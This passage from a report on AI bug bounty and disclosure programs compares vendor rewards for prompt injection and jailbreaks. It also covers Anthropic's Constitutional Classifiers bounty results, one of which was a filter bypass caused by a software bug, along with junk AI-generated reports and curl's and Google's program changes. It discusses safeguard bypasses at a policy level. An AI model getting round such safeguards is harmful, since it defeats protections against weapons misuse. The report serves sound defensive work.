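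Microsoft started its AI bounty in October 2023 with rewards of $2,000 to $15,000, as Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft's new AI bug bounty program has rewards up to 15k* reported. It raised the amounts in November 2024. In February 2025 it began paying up to $5,000 for moderate flaws. Microsoft's *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program* (2025) explains that even moderate flaws can significantly affect the security of its consumer products.

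### How vendors price AI flaws against ordinary ones

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* allows the most direct comparison, because one table covers AI flaws and ordinary flaws in the same product. These are some of its rewards for the highest-quality reports, with the AI-specific types in the last two rows.

| Type of flaw | Critical | Important | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | $30,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
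| Improper access control | $20,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| Information disclosure | $12,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Inference manipulation, including prompt injection | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Working out secrets from a model's answers | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |

Microsoft pays $8,000 for an excellent report of a critical prompt injection, but $10,000 for a poor report of a critical code injection. It prices the AI vulnerability types the same as cross-site scripting, a web flaw that runs an attacker's code in another user's browser. This makes some sense, since both usually harm one user at a time, while code injection can give an attacker the whole server. But the price differences suggest that "critical" doesn't mean the same amount of harm for every type of vulnerability. Microsoft may also be pricing the skill involved. Many people can try a prompt injection in plain English, so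 a company may not need to offer as much to get reports of them.

In September 2025 Microsoft removed model manipulation, which includes poisoned training data, from the reward table. In its terms, Microsoft also refers people who find flaws in OpenAI's underlying model to OpenAI.

Companies would pay different amounts for the flaw in the invented email assistant. The victim had to open a document before the file leaked, so Microsoft would rate the flaw "important" and pay up to $4,000 for a prompt injection. It might pay $6,000 if the leak also qualified as ordinary information disclosure, because Microsoft pays the highest award that applies. Google pays up to $15,000 for leaks of sensitive data from its flagship and standard products, and up to $10,000 for leaks from its other products. The flaw worked often enough to pass OpenAI's 50% rule, so OpenAI could pay up to $7,500.

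GitHub would probably pay nothing for a report of prompt injection through content that the user chose to give an AI tool. GitHub's *Raising the bar*, from May 2026, excludes these attacks because "the user decided to trust that content". That reasoning fits someone who downloads and runs a stranger's program, but it applies badly to AI assistants, because people use them to read documents they have not yet read themselves. Asking for a summary is weak evidence that the user trusts the document. GitHub does say it wants reports of attacks that bypass a real security control without requiring the user to trust malicious content, so a researcher could argue for an exception.

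Jailbreak prices follow a different pattern, in which AI flaws that might help someone build a weapon earn more than flaws that hurt one user. Google pays nothing for any jailbreak, and OpenAI's public programs exclude them, but OpenAI offers $50,000 for one universal biological jailbreak, compared with $30,000 for a typical critical flaw in ChatGPT.

### What AI bounties have found

Early results from security bounties were modest. By mid-June 2023, about two months after it opened, OpenAI's program had attracted over 4,500 researchers and accepted 50 vulnerabilities, with an average payout of about $786, according to The Record's *ChatGPT's maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*. That is about $39,000 in total and one accepted report for every 90 people who signed up, though many of them probably never tested anything.

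The larger companies have paid more. Google had paid over $430,000 for flaws in AI products by October 2025, and Microsoft paid more than $1.6 million in connection with a research challenge and live hacking event in 2025. WBU's *Microsoft now pays up to $30,000 for some AI vulnerabilities* (2025) says this paid for more than 600 vulnerabilities, but the Microsoft vice president it quotes said "submissions". Some of those were presumably invalid, so the average of about $2,700 per submission understates the average payment for a valid report.

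OpenAI's safety program had paid for only six vulnerabilities when the Effective Altruism Forum post appeared, between April and July 2026. The average award over the previous three months was $250, the program's minimum. According to the post, the program began in July 2025, but OpenAI opened it to the public only in March 2026, so it may have begun as a private trial. The post favors the explanation that OpenAI's products were already fairly robust. Other possible explanations are that few people knew about the program and that OpenAI was interpreting its rules strictly to save money. Knowing how many reports OpenAI rejected, and why, would help distinguish between these explanations.

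Anthropic has published the most detailed results for a jailbreak bounty. The bounty tested an early version of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check what users ask a model and what the model answers. Anthropic trained these filters on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. In 2024 it invited 405 people to attack them, and 183 took part. Participants had to get a model protected by the filters to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000.

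In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate from usage logs that participants spent about 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give, and nobody got more than six answers with about the same detail as an unguarded model. One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but its author had benefited from a programming error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. The bounty therefore uncovered a flaw in the surrounding software that a test of the classifier alone would have missed.

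The prototype also refused many harmless requests, which would have made it impractical to release. Anthropic built a more usable version, which proved easier to break than the prototype, and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions. It reported that 339 people took part, that four of them got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak, and that it paid the winners $55,000 in total.

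Later rounds produced more findings. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave paid testers eight questions. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Queries from testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
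|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

Four of the 13 attacks on the earlier classifiers got half-detailed answers to all eight questions, and took 27 hours to find on average. Only one attack on the second system did so, and it took 100 hours to find. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no one got fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the final system, which Anthropic designed for everyday use.

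The rate of vulnerabilities per query halved between the first two systems, but two findings are too few to be sure of the improvement. If the second system had been as weak as the first, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries on average, with about a one-in-five chance of finding two or fewer. The one complete attack took a hundred hours, which is a better sign of progress, though this is only one case.

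### What a bounty with no successful finding proves

If nobody wins a bounty, that sets a limit on how easy the system is to break. Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of *r* per hour. The chance that they find none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*T*. For the 4,720 hours of the 2024 bounty, that rate is about one jailbreak per 1,570 hours. If the system had been easier to break than that, somebody would very probably have broken it. The final system was tested for only 1,700 hours, which gives a weaker limit of about one jailbreak per 570 hours.

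Neither limit is very demanding for a crowd. A hundred people spending 16 hours each would put in 1,600 hours in total, so they could well find one jailbreak of the kind that the 2024 bounty could not rule out.

The calculation also assumes that one tester's hour is as good as another's, and Anthropic's own results contradict this. No single attack in the bounty on the two-stage version answered every question in full detail, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, which took substantial effort and automated tools. A government or a well-funded criminal group could supply both, so the bounty's result is better evidence about amateurs than about the attackers who worry people most.

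Some testers may also have stopped early or not reported what they found. The count leaves out anyone who thinks $15,000 is too little or refuses to sign a confidentiality agreement. The result applies only to the model and filters that people tested, so it becomes less informative with each update.

A company that reports an unsuccessful bounty should therefore also report how many people were active, how many hours they spent, what counted as success, how much they could have earned and how often the system refused harmless requests. Anthropic's two papers report most of this. Without these details, "no one claimed the prize" is much weaker evidence, because a system that nobody attacked would give the same result.

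### How bounties go wrong

Researchers who are paid per report look for the flaws that take the least time to find. Suppose a researcher needs one hour to find a low-severity flaw worth $250 and 200 hours to find a critical one worth $10,000. The researcher earns $250 an hour from low-severity flaws and $50 an hour from the critical one. Raising the critical reward to $30,000 would increase that to only $150 an hour. Paying nothing for low-severity flaws works better, and Microsoft's Copilot bounty table lists $0 for all of them. However, a company may rate a flaw as low-severity because it has misunderstood it, and then researchers have no financial reason to investigate it further.

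Paying by severity can lead to disputes, because the company saves money each time it chooses a lower rating. In Microsoft's table, a prompt injection that needs a click from the victim earns half as much as one that doesn't. Report quality matters even more for some flaws. A critical code injection earns $30,000 with a good report and $10,000 with a poor one. Microsoft judges both the severity and the quality of the report. Fixed prices let researchers know what a rating is worth, but they also make borderline ratings matter more. A company that pays a range can give a borderline report an amount in the middle, while under GitHub's public rates a "critical" rating pays exactly $5,000 more than a "high" one. For jailbreaks, participants can't read the rubric that determines the rating.

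Anthropic's May 2025 campaign lasted about a week. The one universal jailbreak in the bounty on the company's second system took 100 hours, which is ten weeks for someone who can spare ten hours a week. A one-week campaign can reach only people who are free to work on it full time, or who already have a method and want to see whether it transfers. It can show that a new safeguard has no obvious flaw, but it shows little about patient attackers and misses anyone who happens to find a jailbreak a month later. OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved to ongoing programs with rolling applications.

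An AI model can write a convincing vulnerability report in seconds, whether or not the vulnerability exists, and staff may need hours to check it. GitHub described a sharp increase in reports without a working demonstration, and in attack scenarios that turned out to be invalid when its staff examined them. In October 2026, Google temporarily stopped taking product vulnerability reports through its bounty for open-source software after a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*.

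The trouble comes more from unchecked output than from AI itself. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft used AI to examine six open-source projects. They reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports before contacting anyone. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than one in twenty findings led to a report of its own. A bounty hunter who submits all the raw findings leaves the checking to the company, and she has little reason to do it herself if there is no penalty for wrong reports.

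Bounties for AI products are particularly exposed, because staff may have to run an attack many times before they can dismiss a false report.

### GitHub's two programs

In May 2026, GitHub began requiring reports to include a working demonstration of what an attacker could achieve. Reports that say only that something "could lead to" harm now count as incomplete. Researchers may use AI if they check the results, and GitHub asks them to keep reports short because padding makes the finding harder to spot. Staff close reports about problems on GitHub's published list of exclusions as "not applicable". This may lower the researcher's Signal, a HackerOne score that reflects the quality of past reports.

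The queue kept growing, and GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026) announced a larger change in July. GitHub split its bounty into a public program and a permanent, invitation-only "VIP" program, with different payments for reports made on or after July 27.

| Severity | Public program | VIP program |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

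GitHub cut public bug bounty rewards by at least half at every level and moved its top rewards to a VIP tier, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A critical flaw had previously earned $20,000 to $30,000 or more in the public program. GitHub kept the old rates for reports already in its queue. It summed up the purpose as "You earn more by submitting better." VIP researchers also get faster answers and closer contact with GitHub's security engineers.

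A researcher can qualify for the VIP program with one critical-severity finding, two high, four medium or seven low. HackerOne also limits submissions from people whose Signal is below a threshold, allowing newcomers up to four while they establish a record. Someone who sends dozens of unchecked AI reports will therefore run out of attempts quickly, unless they can easily open new accounts.

The division makes sense because GitHub can't tell from a report's first paragraph whether its author has checked it, but a record of valid findings is a good clue. Staff can answer researchers with that record first, and the lower public payouts make speculative reports less profitable. The public program remains open, so researchers GitHub doesn't know can still submit reports.

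The entry rules are less consistent with GitHub's aim of discouraging large numbers of minor findings. Seven low-severity findings earn a researcher $1,750 in the public program and entry to another program that pays $1,000 for each further low-severity finding. Requiring at least one medium-severity finding would fix this and still let newcomers qualify.

Newcomers who report serious flaws are at the greatest disadvantage. GitHub pays $10,000 to a person whose first finding is critical, but at least $30,000 to a VIP who reports the same flaw. The newcomer could be tempted to pass the finding to a VIP and split the money, and GitHub would then learn about the flaw later and credit the wrong person. GitHub has kept the right to pay discretionary bonuses, so it can already prevent this by promising the VIP rate to anyone who reports a critical flaw. Few such reports arrive, so the promise would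 cost little and would not encourage weak reports.

GitHub's July announcement doesn't give the size of its queue or the share of invalid reports, so the change is hard to judge from outside. It would help to know how long each program takes to send a first response, what share of public reports prove valid, and how many newcomers reach the VIP program in a year. If almost none did, the public program would no longer be working as the "feeder" that GitHub intends.

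OpenAI also pays more to people with a good record, through a loyalty scheme with five tiers and larger bonuses at the higher ones, but it raised the base rates for everyone at the same time. Its engineers use the company's own models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities, which may make it easier for OpenAI than for most companies to handle more reports.

Other companies have made smaller changes. Piao and colleagues found two vendors whose policies address researchers' use of AI, including a requirement to disclose it. Three ask researchers to suggest a fix when they report a flaw. A disclosure rule is easy to evade and doesn't show whether a report is correct, so it is better to require a working demonstration. For an AI flaw, the demonstration could be a recording of every attempt, which the company can compare with its own logs before anyone tries to reproduce the attack.

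## Accepting reports without paying for them

A company can do everything described so far, from the first reply to the retest, without paying for reports. An unpaid program, usually called a disclosure program, still needs a scope, a reporting channel and people to triage reports. But staff don't have to decide how many dollars a rating is worth. They also don't have to decide who reported first, because if two people send in the same jailbreak, the company can thank both.

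The company also loses some control because it can't withhold payment from someone who breaks its testing rules or refuses to sign a confidentiality agreement. Someone who expects no money gives up very little by posting a finding online, so an unpaid program has to offer terms that people want to accept.

### What reporters get instead of money

Legal protection is the cheapest thing to offer people who report vulnerabilities. It only helps them if it covers the kind of testing they did, and it often doesn't cover jailbreaking.

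A prompt reply takes more work, because someone has to read the report, but a small team can manage it. curl is a free tool for transferring data that runs in phones, cars, televisions and most online services, and a team of seven handled its security reports. Over 477 reports between 2019 and 2024, the team's median time to first reply was less than an hour, according to *curl bug-bounty stats* by Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and one of its lead developers. The median time to confirm a real security problem was 36 hours. curl was still paying for reports then, but neither figure depends on the payment.

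In its security bounty rules, Anthropic promises to name reporters, with their permission, in anything it publishes about the flaw. A program that doesn't pay can promise the same, but there has to be a public document to name them in. Software flaws usually get an advisory, which curl's team asks the finder to help check, but a jailbreak may never get one. A developer could instead keep a public page listing the people whose reports led to a fix, with the date and general subject.

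Freedom to publish probably matters most to academics and staff at testing organizations, whose careers depend partly on published work. They can lose more by signing a confidentiality agreement than they gain from a bounty.

People often report a flaw because they want it fixed, so the company should tell the reporter when the fix is ready and let her test it. An independent researcher recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave treat this as a warning of what can happen when vendors lose reporters' trust by making legal threats or going back on good-faith commitments.

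### Why people report

*Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (Akgul et al., USENIX Security 2023) covers people who look for bugs in ordinary software. The researchers asked 56 bug hunters to list the benefits and challenges of the work, had 159 rate how much each one mattered, and interviewed 24. Rewards and chances to learn were the most important benefits, and reputation was among the least important. The most serious problems were with communication, such as companies that don't respond and disputes that are hard to resolve.

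If these answers also hold for AI, public credit is a weaker substitute for money than companies might hope, and a good reply works better. A reply that explains why an attack worked, and what stopped it, can also teach the reporter something, and learning is one of the two benefits that bug hunters value most.

People who take part in bounties have already chosen to work for rewards, so the study probably underrepresents those who would report a flaw for nothing or who found one by accident. curl's records include a few people who reported confirmed vulnerabilities but declined the money.

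A program can depend heavily on a few skilled people. According to the same records, curl's bounty had made 69 payments to 27 people by late 2024, and one person had received 25 of them, totaling $29,620. If someone like that leaves when the money stops, the number of reports will hardly change, but the program may lose a third of its valid findings. Stenberg wrote in 2025 that dropping the reward would discourage some highly skilled professionals and that curl might have to accept the loss.

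Evidence about people who test AI models is mostly anecdotal. Many of them already have an employer who pays for the work, so they can afford to report without a reward. Amazon's researchers, for example, found the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension, and FAR.AI tests models for their developers. An independent researcher who lives on bounties can't easily report for free, especially for hard targets. The most thorough attack on one of Anthropic's newer classifiers took 100 hours to find, and few people will do that much unpaid work for a large company.

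A finder may also sell the jailbreak to criminals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recall that Anthropic has warned of this risk where legitimate, well-paid channels don't exist. An unpaid program can't outbid a criminal buyer. It can still reach the larger group of people who would never sell a jailbreak but might not bother to report it.

### Anthropic's open channel for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic's program for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is the clearest example of an unpaid program covering attacks on a model's safeguards. Anyone may submit a finding through HackerOne without signing a confidentiality agreement.

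Accounts differ on whether Anthropic's program pays for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, writing in August 2026, call it "uncompensated". ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards*, a news summary, calls it a bug bounty. In its announcement, Anthropic calls it a HackerOne program and mentions no reward. HackerOne hosts unpaid programs as well as bounties, so ThreatCluster may have assumed it was a bounty because of the platform. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are probably right, since they describe the terms in much more detail.

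In the same announcement, Anthropic explains what it wants Fable 5's safeguards to block, so a reporter can tell roughly which findings matter.

| Category | Examples | Anthropic's intention |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware; hiding an attack from security software | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block it until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
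| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, managing patches | Allow it |

Someone who gets Fable 5 to write ransomware has clearly found something important. Someone who gets it to scan a public website has probably only entered the safety margin, where Anthropic blocks many requests it doesn't consider very dangerous. Getting the model to reveal its system prompt doesn't count, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts.

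The announcement doesn't explain why there is no reward, although Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a biological jailbreak. One possible reason is that cyber jailbreaks would be hard to price, because their severity depends on what other tools can do at the time and Anthropic's scale for rating them is still a draft. Without payments, Anthropic can collect reports before it has settled how much each one is worth. The drawback is that its best-paid testers have a financial reason to work on biology, even if a cyber jailbreak is just as urgent.

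Outsiders would need to know how many reports the program receives, how many Anthropic confirms and how long fixes take to judge how well it works. They would also need to know how many reports came from people reporting to Anthropic for the first time, since reaching such people is the main advantage of an open channel.

### Unpaid addresses beside paid programs

Several developers pay for reports of security flaws and accept reports about a model's answers through a separate channel, without payment. Anthropic has an email address for jailbreaks and a form for those involving biology. SpaceXAI has a safety address, from which Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

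These addresses are better than nothing, but they often come with far fewer commitments than the paid program beside them. In the rules of its security bounty, Anthropic commits to acknowledging a report within three business days, confirming whether the flaw is real, crediting the finder and taking no legal action. These promises cover vulnerabilities, and the same document puts jailbreaks out of scope, so it is unclear whether any of them apply to someone who emails a jailbreak. That person has to supply as much detail as someone reporting for a bounty, with less assurance of an answer. Anthropic could fix this by adding one sentence that extends the promises to people who email jailbreaks.

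An unpaid channel should also make clear that it doesn't pay. The address Anthropic gives for jailbreaks contains the words "bug bounty", which might lead a reporter to expect money. curl now states in its security.txt file that it has no bounty. In his weekly email of March 13, 2026, Stenberg wrote that no reporter had questioned the lack of a reward since.

Anthropic, by contrast, closed its separate HackerOne disclosure program for ordinary security flaws and now directs those reports to its bounty or to a direct submission form. Without the separate program, a reporter doesn't need to work out beforehand whether a finding qualifies for money, and the company can still decline to pay for it.

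### The reasons organizations give for not paying

Open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone to use, give the clearest explanations for not paying for reports. They have less money than AI companies, but some of their reasons could apply to both.

**Rewards attract bad reports.** When curl announced the end of its bounty, it blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith", as quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, temporarily suspended its payments because of many invalid AI-generated reports, according to heise online's *Due to AI*. Nextcloud still accepts reports without paying for them. Submissions to the bounty platform Bugcrowd more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most were false or of low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty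 platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

**Few people are available to handle reports.** In 2025, each report to curl took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, or roughly 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Some of them had only about three hours a week for the project, so one bad report could use up all of that time.

The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that paid people for finding flaws in open-source software, paused its payouts because AI was turning up more flaws than projects could fix. Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, had relied on that fund. It still accepts and triages reports but can no longer pay for them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*.

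A developer that can't afford rewards has a reason not to pay for reports. If it is short of staff, it has a reason to limit any open inbox, paid or unpaid, because removing the reward saves staff time only if it reduces the number of bad reports. Large AI developers can hardly claim to lack money, and Google's arguments against a jailbreak program concern duplicates and the difficulty of judging harm. Developers that hire outside testers before release may also feel less need for a bounty. These contracts are useful, but they can't cover everything that millions of users will try after release.

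Some people suggested that curl charge a small fee for each report, perhaps refundable if the report was valid. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) rejected the idea because international payments and refunds would create more work and some people with real findings wouldn't pay. The second objection is stronger for AI, where a user may find a serious flaw by accident and has no reason to risk money on reporting it.

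### The UK distinction between bounty and disclosure programs

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute treat paid and unpaid reporting of AI vulnerabilities as related options. Their joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*, considers how far the methods of ordinary vulnerability disclosure suit AI safeguards. According to Professional Security, they propose good practice for "Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes" and "Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes". The names follow the usual division between programs that pay for reports and programs that don't, and a safeguard bypass is roughly what this reference calls a jailbreak.

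The agencies drew on the National Cyber Security Centre's existing toolkit for software flaws and on the institute's experience with the public Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, whose entries it helped judge. They want either kind of program to have a clear scope, so that people know what counts as success. Infosecurity Magazine reports that they also advise developers to review their systems internally and address the weaknesses they find before inviting the public. Otherwise outsiders will spend their time on problems the developer already knows about, which leads to disputes over payment in a bounty program and reduces the goodwill that an unpaid program mostly depends on.

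The agencies' warning about the cost of triage applies to unpaid programs too, because confirming an attack takes the same work whether or not the reporter is paid. The agencies add that a developer needs good basic security practices first. A developer that chooses an unpaid program because it seems nearly free will probably understaff it.

The two agencies don't say which kind of program is better. They list what incentives participants need, and how public the programs should be, as questions for further research. They also caution that having a program doesn't by itself make a model safer.

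### curl before and after its bounty

The best record of a bounty program that stopped paying comes from curl, which is ordinary software rather than an AI system. The program opened in April 2019 and paid roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for medium and almost $5,000 for high. By January 2026 it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

Junk reports then overwhelmed the program. In the first half of 2025, about a fifth of submissions were obvious "AI slop", meaning convincing-looking text about flaws that didn't exist. Many of the others were poor too, probably because AI had misled the people who sent them. curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026 and moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. A month later it went back to HackerOne, still without rewards. GitHub's system had sent out whole reports by email and gave the team no way to publish invalid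 reports or discuss a case privately.

The table combines figures that Stenberg published at different times. The share confirmed is the share of reports that the team accepted as vulnerabilities.

| Period | Reward | Reports | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | Yes | 477, or about 7 a month | 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | About 2 a week in the first half | Under 5% |
| February 2026 | No | Fewer than before | No figure |
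| March and April 2026 | No | About twice the 2025 rate | 15% to 16% |
| May 2026 | No | More than 1 a day | No figure |

Ending the bounty seemed to reduce reports, but only for a few weeks. In his weekly email of February 12, Stenberg wrote that reports had become less frequent, though some junk was still arriving. He warned that the drop might be temporary and might come from the move to GitHub. After curl returned to HackerOne, it received more reports than ever.

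The reports were also much better. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April the confirmed share had recovered to its level in the bounty's good years. Weekly samples are small. In the week to April 11, for instance, the team received seven reports and confirmed one, according to Stenberg's weekly email. But later in the year he still described junk reports as practically gone.

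The recovery shouldn't be credited to the end of the rewards, because AI tools for finding flaws improved at about the same time. By April, almost every report to curl showed signs of AI use. When Stenberg informally asked other projects, people from more than two dozen, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, confirmed the same trend. curl's decision can't explain the trend in those projects.

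The bounty also doesn't fully explain curl's flood of reports in 2025. HackerOne figures showed reports to curl rising sharply over four quarters, while reports to Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid bounties, stayed about level or fell slightly. Stenberg still suspects that money was a large part of the reason, but curl was also flooded with reports from March 2026, when it offered no rewards.

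The record supports the narrower conclusion that people will keep sending valid reports for free when the reports take little effort to produce. Stenberg notes that demonstrating a flaw used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work and now takes "a prompt or two". Someone who has spent an evening on a finding may be satisfied with a CVE identifier and a thank-you. That may not be enough for an expert who has spent weeks on a universal jailbreak.

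Without rewards, the workload grew. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* in May that he was spending almost all his days on security reports, and that twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were already waiting for the next release, a record for the project. curl then accepted no vulnerability reports in July. The maintainers came back rested and no emergency occurred, though Stenberg conceded that it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited. An AI developer couldn't safely pause reports for a month, since a new jailbreak can be in wide use within hours.

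On October 26, curl began asking people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Over 90% of its recent reports fell below high severity, so the private queue should get much shorter. Attackers get somewhat more time to exploit the minor flaws, a drawback the project accepted because its staff could handle little more work. An AI developer could try the same with trivial jailbreaks, such as those that produce only rude language, but not with any that yield dangerous instructions.

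curl's most serious flaw in years also arrived without a bounty. An Anthropic employee found it with the company's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for vulnerabilities, and reported it on September 15. The team confirmed it within hours and released a fix on October 14. Since Anthropic employs the finder, the case is weak evidence that independent researchers will give away discoveries of that quality.

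Reports from a well-funded company can also be a burden. On November 5, Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. According to Stenberg in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Of the other four, three weren't bugs and one was completely wrong. The confirmed share was 11%, but this isn't directly comparable with earlier figures because curl had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability. The team had to read all 45 reports, even though nobody had sent them in the hope of a reward.

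### Google's freeze of its open-source program

Google also stopped paying for reports of flaws in ordinary software in 2026 and then, unlike curl, stopped accepting them. Its Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program opened in August 2022 and covers Google projects such as the programming language Go and the app toolkit Flutter. Rewards ranged from $100 to $31,337.

Rudra (2026), in *Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program*, recounts that Google's engineers wrote in March 2026 that AI-generated reports were flooding the program. Some reports described flaws that didn't exist, and others described real coding errors with little effect on security. Google first asked for stronger proof. For memory errors in its two most important groups of projects, a reporter had to reproduce the flaw with an existing automated test or point to a fix the project had already accepted.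 In April, Google stopped offering money or credit for product flaws in its standard and low-priority projects.

On October 1, Google went further and stopped accepting reports of product flaws for every group of projects. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Google blamed a sharp increase in automated submissions, nearly all of them invalid. Google still accepts and rewards reports about how it builds and distributes the software. It calls the freeze temporary and expects to give an update in early 2027.

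Google gave no report counts in its statement and described the invalid share only as "the vast majority," so outsiders can't tell whether the April cuts reduced the junk in the lower groups. Google later closed those groups too, which suggests that the cuts didn't help much, but it may just have wanted one rule for the whole program.

Stenberg saw junk reports to curl almost disappear in the spring, while Google was still complaining of them in October. Google's program still paid for flaws in its top projects, which fits the theory that money attracts bad reports. But the program also covers many projects and belongs to a famous company, which may attract more careless automated submissions whether or not it pays.

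Google still pays outsiders through other programs. It paid a record $17.1 million across its programs in 2025 and expected the total to rise in 2026, according to SecurityWeek. Flaws in open-source projects closely tied to its AI products go to the separate AI program, which the freeze didn't affect.

For open-source software, Google suggests that people write patches instead. Its Patch Rewards Program pays $100 to $15,000 for a patch, but only after it has stayed in the project for a month. This guards well against invented flaws because the project's maintainers have to accept the patch before Google pays. Outsiders can't patch a hosted AI model in the same way. The nearest equivalent would be to submit examples that train a classifier to catch an attack. A developer could test these automatically before a person reads the report.

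## Comparing the cost and yield of paid and unpaid programs

A company choosing between a bounty and an unpaid program needs to know how many more real flaws a bounty would uncover and how much each additional one would cost to find. Rewards are only part of that cost, because the company also pays staff to check every report, including the invalid ones.

### The cost of a valid report

Suppose a company receives *N* reports a year, of which a share *v* are valid. Checking one report costs *c* on average, and the mean reward for a valid one is *R*. The program also has a fixed cost *F*, for things like platform fees and a manager's salary. The total for the year is *cN* + *RvN* + *F*. Dividing by the number of valid reports, *vN*, gives:

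Cost per valid report = *c*/*v* + *R* + *F*/(*vN*)

The first term is easy to forget. If one report in ten is valid, the company pays for ten checks to get one finding.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) uses a similar formula for software flaws that AI models find, but leaves out the reward. It assumes that an expert needs half an hour to two hours to check a report and costs $100 to $250 an hour, or $50 to $500 per report. The invented example below uses $300.

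| | Unpaid program | Bounty | Bounty flooded with invalid reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 600 | 3,000 |
| Valid reports | 20 (20%) | 60 (10%) | 60 (2%) |
| Checking, at $300 each | $30,000 | $180,000 | $900,000 |
| Rewards, at $2,000 each | $0 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Fixed cost | $20,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Total | $50,000 | $360,000 | $1,080,000 |
| Cost per valid report | $2,500 | $6,000 | $18,000 |
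| Cost per extra valid report | | $7,750 | $25,750 |

The last row matters most when deciding whether to offer a bounty. The company could get 20 findings for $50,000 without one. Adding a bounty costs another $310,000 and yields only 40 more findings, at $7,750 each. Of that $310,000, $40,000 pays for 20 reports that people would have sent for free.

### What decides the answer

The bounty is justified if an extra finding is worth more to the company than it costs. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, ties a report's value partly to the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw before the company's own experts did. If that chance is 2% and an attack would cost $500,000, the finding is worth $10,000. That value would justify the bounty at $7,750 per extra finding but not at $25,750.

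Most findings are worth much less than the most severe ones. Walshe and Simpson's *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs* found that 8.5% of a sample of 3,000 disclosed reports on HackerOne were critical. At that rate, three or four of the 40 extra findings would be critical, and a company that cared only about those would be paying about $91,000 for each.

A flood of invalid reports counts against the bounty only if the rewards caused it. The table assumes they did, so it adds the 2,400 additional invalid reports only to the bounty program. If people would have sent them anyway, the unpaid program would have to check them too, and its total would rise to $770,000. Both programs would then be far more expensive, but each extra finding from the bounty would again cost $7,750, as it did without the flood. curl had floods of reports both with and without rewards, so its experience doesn't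 settle which assumption is right.

Cutting rewards saves little when a bounty is flooded with reports. In the flooded bounty, halving the reward would lower the cost of an extra finding from $25,750 to $24,250, even if no researcher left. Halving the cost of checking reports in both programs instead would lower it to $14,875.

### Studies of ordinary software

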